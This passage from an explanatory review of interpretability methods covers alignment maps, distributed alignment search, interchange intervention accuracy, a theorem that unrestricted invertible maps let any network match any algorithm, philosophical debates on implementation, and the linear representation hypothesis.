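We convert the new variables back to the old ones, apply the old rules and convert the result to the new variables. Since this loses nothing, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every translation is an exact transformation. A translation can't fail, so by itself it isn't evidence for anything. An alignment map is a translation that changes only the variables of the layer we are studying.

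Setting one of the new variables may require a complicated operation on the old ones. For example, we can re-describe a variable that holds a whole number as a list of digits. Setting the tens digit to 5 then turns 372 into 352 and 418 into 458, so the result depends on the original number. As with ordinary interventions, we can set two different digits in either order with the same result, and if we set the same digit twice, only the later setting counts. A set of operations with these properties is an *intervention algebra*. Flipping a bit doesn't qualify, because a second flip restores the original value.

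An algorithm A is an *abstraction-under-translation* of a network N if we can translate N so that A is a constructive abstraction of the result. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard offered this only as a necessary condition for implementing a computation, and left open which translations to allow. In a later version of the same paper, they define implementation relative to a set C of allowed translations.

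### Searching for a rotation

For a trained network, nobody knows in advance which translation to try. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn one, called *distributed alignment search* (DAS). For a single variable such as B1 it works as follows:

1. Choose the algorithm, a layer (and in a transformer a token), and the number k of dimensions that B1 may occupy.
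2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the answer that each swap should produce.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation. For each pair, rotate both hidden states, copy k coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's answers move towards the algorithm's. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) stresses, the network and the algorithm stay fixed, and only the alignment changes.
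5. On new pairs, measure the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Only the k chosen directions matter for the swap. If they are the columns of a matrix U, the hidden state after the swap is

h_base + U Uᵀ (h_source − h_base).

The intervention replaces the base state's component in the chosen subspace with the source's and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. *Arithmetic in the Wild* learns such a matrix directly for Llama. Rotating the k directions among themselves leaves U Uᵀ unchanged, so DAS can find a subspace for B1 but no preferred coordinates inside it.

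Several later methods try to reduce the number of choices in step 1. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS needs a manual search over k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a learned mask, which gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value is mixed in. *PLOT* (2026) addresses the choice of where to look for a variable, which can otherwise require fitting a rotation at one site after another. Each extra layer, token or size a researcher tries also adds a chance of getting a high score by luck, so the pairs used for the final score should not be used to make these choices.

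An IIA means little until we know what an empty alignment would score. In an empty alignment, the k directions have no effect on the output, so swapping them never changes the answer. In hierarchical equality with 16 equally likely inputs, swapping B1 should change the answer for half the pairs, so the empty alignment is right on the other half and scores 50%. If the variable should change the answer for only one pair in ten, it would score 90%. An average can also hide a systematic failure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as one of many ways to grade an approximate match, and others use the worst case instead of the average.

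### The result that made rotations standard

Before DAS, researchers looked for variables in separate groups of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues compared that approach with DAS on hierarchical equality. They trained small ReLU networks on the task, with each object represented by a random vector, and the networks reached 100% accuracy even on objects absent from training. The table gives the IIA at the first layer; an IIA of 0.50 is about chance. The result for the learned rotation comes from a network with 16 neurons per layer and uses eight dimensions per variable.

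| How the variables map to the layer | Both equalities | Left equality | First argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Best group found by direct search | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neuron groups closest to a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The rotation gave a perfect match, while groups of neurons fell far short. The match was specific to the algorithm, since the "first argument" algorithm stayed at chance. It also depended on the layer. In the same 16-neuron network, the score for "both equalities" fell to 0.57 at the second layer and 0.50 at the third, presumably because the network had combined the two relations by then.

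We can be less sure that neuron groups fail than that the rotation succeeds. The direct search tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, but the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The search missed better groups, since the ones derived from a rotation scored 0.73. Trying all 12,870 ways to split 16 neurons into two sets of eight would have taken under four hours at the speed Geiger, Wu and colleagues report, about one second per grouping.

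The 0.90 for "left equality" reveals a weakness in DAS too. The rotation that scored 1.00 for "both equalities" already contains an eight-dimensional subspace for B1, and swapping that subspace does what the "left equality" algorithm requires. Gradient descent must therefore have missed a rotation that scores close to 1.00. So a DAS score is only a lower bound on the best rotation's score, and a low score refutes a claim only as far as we trust the search to find the best rotation.

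High scores have a different weakness, because the published figures come from the same pairs used to train the rotation. This hardly matters here, since a rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles and there were 640,000 training pairs. A full rotation of 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million angles, so only a score on new pairs is informative. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-dimensional input. A match can also run through a spurious pathway, which is the subject of *Parasite Features*.

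These results don't settle whether the first layer compares the objects or merely keeps the two pairs apart, since either would give a score of 1.00. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by freezing the subspace for left equality and searching inside it for a smaller subspace that carries the identity of the first object. They found none, with an IIA of about 0.51. The search covered only linear subspaces and could have missed one, but its score was at chance, far from the near misses above.

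On a language task, the same test had the opposite outcome. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "someone is talking in a car" follows from "someone is talking in a taxi". A version of BERT trained on this task matched an algorithm with the variable "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. But a smaller subspace inside the one for that variable carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded that the larger subspace held the identities of the two words and not the relation between them. Without this second search, the perfect scores on the two tasks would have seemed equally good evidence that a network had computed a relation.

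### A circuit that matches only under translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a pair of circuits to ask how much translation to allow. M is the "both equalities" algorithm. M* is the circuit from the first section whose output copies D2, the final answer, and ignores D1 = (x1 = x2). M* computes D2 from all four inputs in one step, so it has no separate variable for the second equality.

As before, the translation keeps D1 as B1 and turns D2 into B2 = (D1 = D2):

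| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | False |
| False | True | False | False |
| False | False | False | True |

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), only the first pair matches. D1 is True, D2 is False, and both circuits answer False. If we force B1 to False in M, neither pair counts as matching, and M answers True. Forcing D1 to False in M* doesn't change its answer, because the output ignores D1. To make B1 False while B2 stays False, we need the third row of the table, where D1 is False and D2 is True. M* then answers True as well.

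To force B1 to False in M* for any input, we hold D1 at False and change D2's rule to "x3 and x4 differ". To force B1 to True, we hold D1 at True and change D2's rule to "x3 and x4 are equal". If we also fix B2, D2 becomes a constant. With these operations, M* responds to every intervention exactly as M does.

Even so, there are good reasons to deny that M* implements M. M ends by comparing B1 with B2, and no part of M* does this. The comparison happens in the translation, because τ⁻¹ has to compute D2 as (B1 = B2) before M* can copy it. The rotated network, by contrast, undid the mixing itself before it used the values.

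D1 is also idle, so removing it from M* changes no outputs. But the middle layer is then left with a single bit, and no invertible map can turn that into both B1 and B2. The match therefore depends on an idle component. M, by contrast, can't solve the task without B1.

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply from the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* view of explanation. On this view, we explain a system by finding what makes a difference to it, so that we can answer questions about what would have happened and, at least in principle, control it. M lets us do both for M*. It correctly predicts the effect of any change to B1 or B2, and some operation on M* produces that effect. The operations also form an intervention algebra, so we can change one variable and leave the other alone. Someone who still objects has to appeal to something other than control, such as a notion of which parts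 are natural or an independent theory of representation.

This reply establishes that M is a reliable guide to controlling M*. It does not address structural facts about the circuit, such as the fact that D1 is idle, which are what people usually want to know when they ask which algorithm a system uses. The reply is also too broad to settle that question, because it applies to nearly every algorithm for a task when C is unrestricted, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the unease about M* to the further demand that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. A researcher can exclude M* outright by restricting C to linear maps, under which it fails.

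### Information, use and misrepresentation

People who claim that a network implements M usually also want to say that some part of it *represents* whether the second pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for this from earlier work by Harding. A part R of a system represents a property P, in the context of a task, if

- R carries information about P;
- the system uses that information to perform the task;
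- R can misrepresent P.

B2 in the circuit M meets all three conditions. When M runs normally, B2 is True exactly when x3 and x4 are equal. M needs this value to compute the right answer. If we force B2 to False while x3 and x4 are equal, B2 misrepresents them, which makes the output wrong.

A successful probe supports only the first condition. In the base-digit networks that Darade and Thorat studied, the hidden state at the digit-position token carried information about the quotient, but the output positions did not use it along the tested route. An interchange intervention can support both other conditions. In the thirteen-neuron network, we ran the base input (1, 1, 1, 0) but replaced the values of the first two neurons with their values from an input whose first pair differs. Those neurons then misrepresented the base's first pair, and the network gave exactly the wrong answer for the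 base that this mistake should produce.

The conditions don't settle the dispute over M*, because we first have to decide what R is. If R is D1, it carries information about the first pair, but the circuit doesn't use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard instead identify R with the operation that changes D1 and D2 together, and conclude that M* meets all three conditions. Accepting this operation as a representation means accepting the translation behind it, so the choice of C already settles whether M* meets the conditions.

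### Which re-encodings preserve a match

Suppose a constructive abstraction gives each variable a separate block of coordinates, and someone then re-encodes the hidden state. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which re-encodings are certain to preserve the abstraction. The question comes from research on *identifiability*, which studies when evidence and assumptions leave only one explanation, up to stated transformations. Some methods achieve only *block identifiability*, meaning that they recover each block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it.

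Zaghw and colleagues prove that a re-encoding preserves every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks if and only if it has two parts:

1. an invertible map inside each block, which can be as non-linear as we like;
2. a reordering of the coordinates, with each block keeping track of where its coordinates went.

Changes inside a block are harmless. A constructive abstraction may compute a variable from its block with any function, so the new function can undo the change first. We still set the variable by setting the whole block to a fixed value, although that value is different.

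Mixing across blocks can destroy both properties. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, x1 and x2 are bits in separate blocks, and the re-encoding is

(y1, y2) = (x1 ⊕ x2, x2),

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. To recover x1, we now need both y1 and y2. Setting x1 to 0 means copying y2 into y1, so the value we put there depends on the current state. The result is still an exact transformation, but no longer a constructive abstraction in which each variable has its own block. M* has the same structure. It stores B1 together with (B1 = B2), which mixes the two blocks of M in the same way, apart from a negation.

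The theorem shows that once we have fixed the blocks, enlarging C to include arbitrary maps inside them adds nothing, because constructive abstraction already allows those maps. The important choice is how far C may mix one block with another. Rotations can mix blocks too. The rotated version of the small network mixed h1, from the block for B1, with h3, from the block for B2, which is why direct swaps of the stored values often failed. DAS searches for a rotation that undoes such mixing.

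A particular abstraction may survive more re-encodings than the theorem guarantees. Suppose four bits are split into the blocks {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, and the abstraction's variables are x1 ⊕ x2 and x3 ⊕ x4. Replacing x1 by x1 ⊕ x3 and x2 by x2 ⊕ x3 mixes the blocks but preserves x1 ⊕ x2, because x3 either flips both bits or flips neither. The theorem excludes this re-encoding only because it would break some other abstraction on the same blocks, such as one that keeps the full value of each block.

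Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with autoencoders, networks that compress an observation into a short code and reconstruct the observation from it. The data came from two pairs of hidden factors, and each autoencoder's code had two blocks. They worked out how to change one factor by editing a block in a reference model, then transferred the edit to separately trained models using maps fitted block by block. The normalized squared error of the edited outputs was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction.

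This was a favourable setting. The autoencoders' design matched the process that generated the data, and six of the ten additional models reconstructed the data too poorly to be included. The theorem also starts from known blocks and a known exact abstraction, so we can use it to check whether a match carries over to another encoding, but not whether we should have accepted the match.

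## Can any network be made to match any algorithm?

Any network that meets five fairly mild conditions can be made to match any algorithm if the admissible class C contains every invertible map. Sutter and colleagues proved this in 2025, but philosophers have argued about a similar claim about rocks and walls since the 1980s. Their dispute helps explain the theorem, because the proof uses a loophole that one of them had already found.

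### Putnam's rock

A *finite-state automaton* is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor. If they were right and running the right program were enough to have a mind, rocks and walls would have minds.

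Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore group the states it passes through by the minute, and call the groups s1 to s7. If "A" means s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" means s2, s4 or s6, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does. We can match any other automaton by grouping the states differently.

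Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched only a single run of the automaton. The automaton's rule for A has to hold however the rock gets into A, but slightly different weather might have sent the rock from s1 to a state outside the list. Putnam's grouping also leaves out any rules the automaton has for states that this run never visits. Interpretability researchers intervene on networks for much the same reason.

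However, Chalmers found that even this stricter standard is too easy to meet. A device that outputs 0 for every number it receives, but keeps a list of its inputs, can meet the standard for an automaton that tests each number for primality and then outputs 0. We can map each possible list to the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Each new input makes the list longer, and the longer list maps to the automaton's correct next state, so the automaton's rules hold for every possible sequence of inputs. A dial with some unused settings can stand for any states that no sequence reaches. The device therefore counts as testing for primes, although it never divides anything.

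To exclude such cases, Chalmers turned to automata whose states have several components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of component values. Giving each component its own list of inputs doesn't meet this standard, because a component's next value usually depends on the other components too.

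Chalmers conceded one loophole: a system can pass if every component records the complete previous state of all the components. With three components, each record at least triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, which is more than any real object could store. Chalmers still thought such a system should not count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but left the details open.

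Others questioned the standard. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that any open system matches an automaton's run on one fixed input for a limited time. Such a match doesn't help here, because algorithms for the same task differ in how they respond to interventions. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* (2012) argues that the stricter theories still permit a weaker result, that it is physically possible for one system to implement several complex automata at once.

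Chalmers could dismiss the loophole as physically impossible, but it returns for neural networks when C is unrestricted. In the mathematical description of a network, a coordinate is a real number with infinitely many digits, so it can hold a record of any length without taking up more room. An alignment map also removes the requirement of separate regions, because each new coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer. We can't simply restore that requirement, because it would exclude every distributed encoding, including those that a rotation undoes. Chalmers suspected that the requirement was too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may keep one variable in different places at different times.

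### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions about a network N, an algorithm A and the task that A solves:

1. The inputs are *countable*, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images are countable, but lists of arbitrary real numbers are not.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no two of them share a hidden state.
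3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some hidden state at that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, each layer has an invertible map under which N matches A exactly on every interchange intervention, including those that swap several variables at once or copy a value from a run in which we have already intervened.

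The second assumption is plausible for transformers. Two different hidden states can become identical at the next layer only if some weight takes one exact value, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of taking that value. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero. This argument applies to transformers before training and assumes no rounding.

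The third assumption can fail in language models. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in the hidden state, so there may be tokens the model can never rank first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### How the proof builds the map

Suppose a network that solves hierarchical equality has a two-neuron layer that gives each of the 16 binary inputs a different hidden state. We want this layer to match the "left equality" algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is B1 = (x1 = x2).

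1. Read each input as a binary number from 0 to 15, so that (1, 1, 1, 0) is 14. Let the map send the hidden state for input n to the coordinates (n, n). Either coordinate now identifies the whole input by itself.
2. Assign the first coordinate to B1 and keep the second as a spare. We can read B1 from the first coordinate by looking up which input it stands for and comparing x1 with x2.
3. Choose a base b and a different source s. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (s, b). No input produces this pair, so we haven't yet decided which hidden state it stands for.
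4. Work out what the algorithm answers after the same swap. The pair (s, b) contains everything we need, because s determines B1, and b determines x3 and x4.
5. Find a hidden state that we haven't used yet and from which the later layers give that answer. Let the map send this state to (s, b).
6. Do the same for all 240 pairs in which s and b differ, with a new hidden state each time. Then extend the map to all other hidden states in any way that keeps it invertible.

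Step 5 always succeeds. If a hidden state leads to an answer without a tie, the infinitely many states close enough to it lead to the same answer. In the general case, runs and swaps use only countably many hidden states, but uncountably many lie this close, so some are always unused. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and the spare coordinates preserve the information about earlier swaps.

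Each coordinate thus records the complete state, as in the loophole that Chalmers described. The answers after a swap come from the algorithm, which we ran ourselves in step 4. We can see how little they depend on the network by matching the same layer to the "first argument" algorithm, which copies x1. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 0, 0) as the source:

- Under "left equality", B1 becomes True, as in the source. The base's second pair still differs, so the answer is False.
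- Under "first argument", x1 becomes 0, which gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Now both pairs differ, so the answer is True.

To match the second algorithm, we only have to choose a different hidden state in step 5, one that leads to True. The two maps are identical on the 16 states that occur in ordinary runs. The algorithms disagree on 128 of the other 240 pairs, and for each of these we can choose the answer we need. Even if we picked all 240 answers by tossing a coin, some invertible map would match them perfectly. Because we can pass the test with any of the 2²⁴⁰ possible sets of answers, we learn nothing about how the network works by passing it.

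### Claims that the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to the thirteen-neuron network for hierarchical equality. The network's first layer gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same values, which violates the second assumption. The claim that this layer copies x1 can therefore still be refuted, even if C includes every invertible map.

We can work out how badly it fails. After a swap, the network's output can depend only on the two hidden states. The "first argument" algorithm, however, compares the source's x1 with the base's x2. If the first pair differs in both inputs, layer one preserves these values, because it records which member of the pair is larger. This happens for a quarter of all combinations. For the rest, at least one of the two values is missing, and combinations with the same hidden states need the answer True exactly as often as False. So the best possible score for any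 map is

1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5%.

The theorem also doesn't cover an algorithm that is too long for the network. For example, ten steps that each depend on the one before don't fit into six layers. A wrong answer from the network on an ordinary input still refutes the claim for every C.

When the assumptions hold and C is unrestricted, N counts as implementing every algorithm for the task, so the claim that it implements A is uninformative. The claim that B1 is in layer 3 is also uninformative if it means only that some map places B1 there, because some map also places it in every other layer with enough room.

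Claims that limit C can still be false, as can claims about how complicated a map has to be or whether a map fitted to some inputs works on others. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. The map in the proof is a table with an entry for each pair of inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof does not require the map to be continuous, and there is no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data.

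### Learned maps for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They compared three classes. The strictest leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best groups. The second contains rotations, as in DAS. The third consists of *reversible networks*, which are neural networks that we can always run backwards. Each layer of a reversible network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

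c = a + F(b) and d = b + G(c),

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo this, we first compute b = d − G(c) and then a = c − F(b). This works whatever F and G compute, so the map stays invertible while training adjusts them. More layers and larger F and G allow more complicated maps.

One set of experiments used hierarchical equality, with each object represented as a list of four random numbers. The networks were multi-layer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) with three layers of 16 neurons. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

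Another set of experiments used indirect-object identification and four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two introduced. The algorithm answers with the other name. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the first name is repeated, so the answer is "Mary". If we copy the variable from a sentence that repeats the second name into this one, the answer should change to "John". For each model, the map was trained on about a million swaps at the middle layer.

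| Network | Solves the task? | Algorithm | IIA with a reversible network as the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained perceptron | Yes | Both equalities; left equality | Near 100% at every layer |
| Trained perceptron | Yes | First argument | About 50% |
| Untrained perceptron | No | Both equalities | Over 80% |
| Untrained Pythia, all four sizes | No | Which name is repeated | 100% |
| Trained Pythia, 31M and 70M | No | Which name is repeated | Lower than before training |
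| Trained Pythia, 410M | Yes | Which name is repeated | Near 100% |

The first row undermines a main finding from DAS, that the match with "both equalities" gets much worse after the first layer. The difference between the layers disappears with reversible networks.

The untrained networks are more troubling because they have random weights and can't do the task. The theorem doesn't strictly cover them, because they violate the fifth assumption. (The perceptrons also violate the first, since their inputs are arbitrary real numbers.) But the construction in the proof shows why failing at the task hardly matters. The network's own answers affect the score only when the swap leaves the hidden state unchanged. If our two-neuron network got half of its 16 inputs wrong but could still produce both answers, a map could match the algorithm on all 240 pairs of different inputs and on 8 of the 16 pairs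 in which base and source are the same, for a score of 97%. With a million different sentences, base and source are hardly ever the same, so the score can be nearly perfect.

The untrained perceptron doesn't compare objects, so a map that gets over 80% of swaps right must do most of the comparing itself. The score comes from swaps with objects that weren't in the map's training data, so the map learned something general about equality and didn't just overfit. However, the score is the best of five attempts, and chance would give an IIA of 50%.

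In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues put a known algorithm into the network. The task involves six objects, x1 to x6, and the answer is yes if x3 = x4 and at least one of x1 = x2 and x5 = x6 holds. One algorithm first computes "x1 = x2 and x3 = x4" and "x3 = x4 and x5 = x6", then checks whether either is true. The other first computes "x3 = x4" and "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6", then checks whether both are true.

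They trained one perceptron to store the first algorithm's intermediate values in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same for the second algorithm. At that layer, rotations gave perfect IIA for the algorithm each network had learned, and about 75% and 65% for the other one. Reversible networks used as maps gave perfect or nearly perfect IIA for both algorithms, so the scores no longer distinguished the algorithm in the network from the alternative.

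### The algorithm that did not match

The "first argument" algorithm stayed near 50% with all three classes of map. If the trained perceptron had lost x1, as the thirteen-neuron network does, the result would be a genuine refutation. To look for lost information, Sutter and colleagues compared the hidden states of 1.28 million random inputs, repeated the search with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same hidden state.

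However, the perceptron pushes some hidden states very close together. The closest pairs of inputs that agree on both equalities are about half as far apart as the closest pairs that don't. By the third layer, they are about 45 times closer. The differences that still identify x1 are so small that a map would have to magnify them enormously.

The reversible network apparently wasn't powerful enough to do so. It scored no more than 55% even on its training swaps. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them, presumably because it could memorise so few. The failure on new swaps is therefore evidence about how hard x1 is to use, but doesn't show that x1 is gone.

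Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this difficulty when discussing the theorem, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required interventions. That is true of the "first argument" algorithm, but in most of the other experiments the networks learned the interventions well.

A search for a match can also fail because the map was poorly trained. Sutter and colleagues repeated the Pythia experiment on five versions of the 410M model, trained from different random seeds. In one version, they found no match even with a complex map, although the model had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't tuned the map's training well enough. In an untrained 31M model, the map's error stayed level for about two thousand training steps and then fell suddenly, so someone who had stopped earlier would have reported a failure.

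### Accuracy against complexity

Enlarging the class C never lowers the best achievable IIA, because the larger class still contains every map in the smaller one. Choosing the class with the highest score therefore always leads to the largest class, where the score is meaningless. But a small class may miss variables that the network uses but stores in a complicated form. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Probing researchers faced the same choice between simple and accurate probes and never settled it.

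Measurements of the 410M Pythia model during training illustrate the problem. The model starts to get the task right at around step 3,000. The match with the algorithm depends on the map:

- A reversible network with eight layers matches almost perfectly throughout, even before training begins.
- One with four layers does nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000.
- Reversible networks with one or two layers reach a perfect match only as training advances.
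- Rotations come close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their score rises roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

Rotations find the algorithm only once the model can do the task. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations therefore give the right answer, but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may be doing part of the task.

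The simplest map that gives a perfect match becomes simpler as the model learns, so its complexity seems to reflect something about the network. Measuring this complexity is more informative than a single score, but we still don't know how simple a map has to be before we may say that the network implements the algorithm. The answer depends on how we measure complexity, and counting the layers in a reversible network is only one way to do that.

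Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing C case by case. Researchers with good reason to think that a network stores the relevant variables linearly can restrict C to linear maps. Others have to examine how accuracy changes with complexity. Their later paper, *Parasite Features*, describes the same tension as a trade-off between expressivity and identifiability. More expressive maps are more likely to find spurious pathways, such as one through which a subject's gender controls a verb's number. The paper still advises trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, because the network may store the variable non-linearly.

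### A recipe for control

Geiger, Harding and Icard view the theorem positively, comparing it to *internal model principles* such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results, which allow internal structure to be inferred from successful behaviour. The theorem can be read in the same way, since it implies that if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves it, some set of operations on the network makes it respond as that algorithm would. The proof shows how to construct these operations, although doing so may not be feasible in practice.

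In the small example, we set B1 in the two-neuron layer by first running the algorithm to find out what the answer should be, and then putting the layer into a state that leads to that answer. This lets us control the output, but we could control the output of a network with random weights just as well, provided that both answers were reachable. Because most of the recipe doesn't depend on the network's success at the task, it establishes less about the network than the comparison with internal model principles suggests.

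Geiger, Harding and Icard accept such a match as an implementation, as they did with the circuit M*, but don't claim it is enough for understanding. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and often we can't say exactly which inputs the task includes. Suppose a child can solve hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect her to solve it with arrows too, as long as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A table of responses to shapes and faces wouldn't let us predict that.

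Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 410M Pythia model. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the two sets shared no names, the reversible network no longer matched the algorithm to the untrained model. It still matched the algorithm perfectly to the trained model, and rotations also did reasonably well there. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't, which the earlier scores had not done.

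The perceptron results show why this test is not enough on its own. Every object in the test swaps was new, yet the map for the untrained network still scored over 80%. A powerful enough map can itself learn a rule as simple as equality, and that rule works on new objects even if the network has learned nothing.

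## Does allowing only linear maps solve the problem?

If unrestricted maps make every claim true, an obvious fix is to restrict them, and most researchers already allow only linear ones. They justify this with the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store variables in linear subspaces of their activations. If the hypothesis is true, a linear map is enough to find a variable.

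The linear representation hypothesis can be about all the features a network uses (the strong form) or only some of them (the weak form). One good counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. To assess an implementation claim, we need to know whether the variable in question is represented linearly at the layer in question.

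### Reasons to expect linear codes

A layer first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that a next layer with d neurons consists of only d linear probes. That layer can therefore read a variable directly if it lies in a linear subspace, whereas the network would need further computation to decode a more complicated representation. Restricting claims to linear maps still permits many features, because the number that a layer can store and retrieve linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

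Linear maps also can't compute much of the algorithm themselves. For example, they can't compute whether x1 = x2 from separately stored x1 and x2, or make the circuit that copies D2 match the "both equalities" algorithm.

Training can favour linear codes too. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out when this happens in a simple case. Their inputs have two binary properties, such as shape and colour. Subtracting the average hidden state for red circles from the average for red squares gives one difference vector, and doing the same for blue shapes gives another. If the two vectors point the same way, one direction encodes shape whatever the colour. The cosine of the angle between them, α, measures how closely they align.

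What lowers α is an "interaction" component, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Let ν be the strength of this component divided by the strength of the shape component, with νx for the inputs and νy for the training targets. In a two-layer linear network, α ends up at

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy)).

If the targets encode shape and colour separately, νy is 0 and α is 1, however entangled the inputs are. If each of the four combinations has its own unrelated label, νy is 1. With νx = 0.25, α is only 1/3, so the two shape directions are about 70 degrees apart.

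The formula assumes that the output weights are always optimal and that the data are symmetric in both properties. Yang and colleagues extended parts of the theory to deeper networks, where α improves with depth, and to very wide non-linear networks. They proved that ReLU and a smooth S-shaped function weaken the alignment, so a concept is closer to linear just before the non-linearity than just after it. They found the same pattern in Gemma 4, a language model, and DINOv3, an image model.

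The theory therefore predicts linear codes only under certain conditions. Lee and colleagues note that two much-cited earlier theorems apply only to the last layer, just before the model turns its hidden state into a prediction. In two language models, researchers found linear codes for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

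### Curves inside linear subspaces

Many reported counterexamples are weaker objections to linear maps than they seem. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers along a helix. Lee and colleagues count these as counterexamples because no single direction encodes the day. Geiger and colleagues describe the weekday circle as a multi-dimensional *linear* feature because it lies in a flat subspace. Their description is the relevant one for an implementation claim, since an alignment map only has to give the variable its own group of coordinates, and the variable's values can form a circle within that group.

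To break lines at a fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has to track how many characters the current line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the model's average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the count doesn't increase along a single direction. When the researchers replaced the average state for one count with that for another, within those six dimensions only, the model changed where it broke the line.

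The model also reads this curve with matrices. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the dot product is large when the count is a certain distance from the line width. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate how many characters remain. A rotation is enough to isolate the code even though it is curved.

Curvature matters more when an intervention uses values between those that real inputs produce. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state gradually from one weekday to another. When the state followed the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order. A straight path made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words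 more probable than any day. An interchange intervention on the whole subspace avoids this problem because it copies a complete value from a real run.

A circle may also have no role in the step we are studying. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents months in a circle at the word "August". But at layer 18, where it combines the two numbers, the position that produces the answer has no circle of twelve months. The model adds 6 and 8 using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among others, and later turns 14 into February. Eight-dimensional subspaces were enough to isolate the starting month and the offset with more than 95% accuracy.

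### The Othello board
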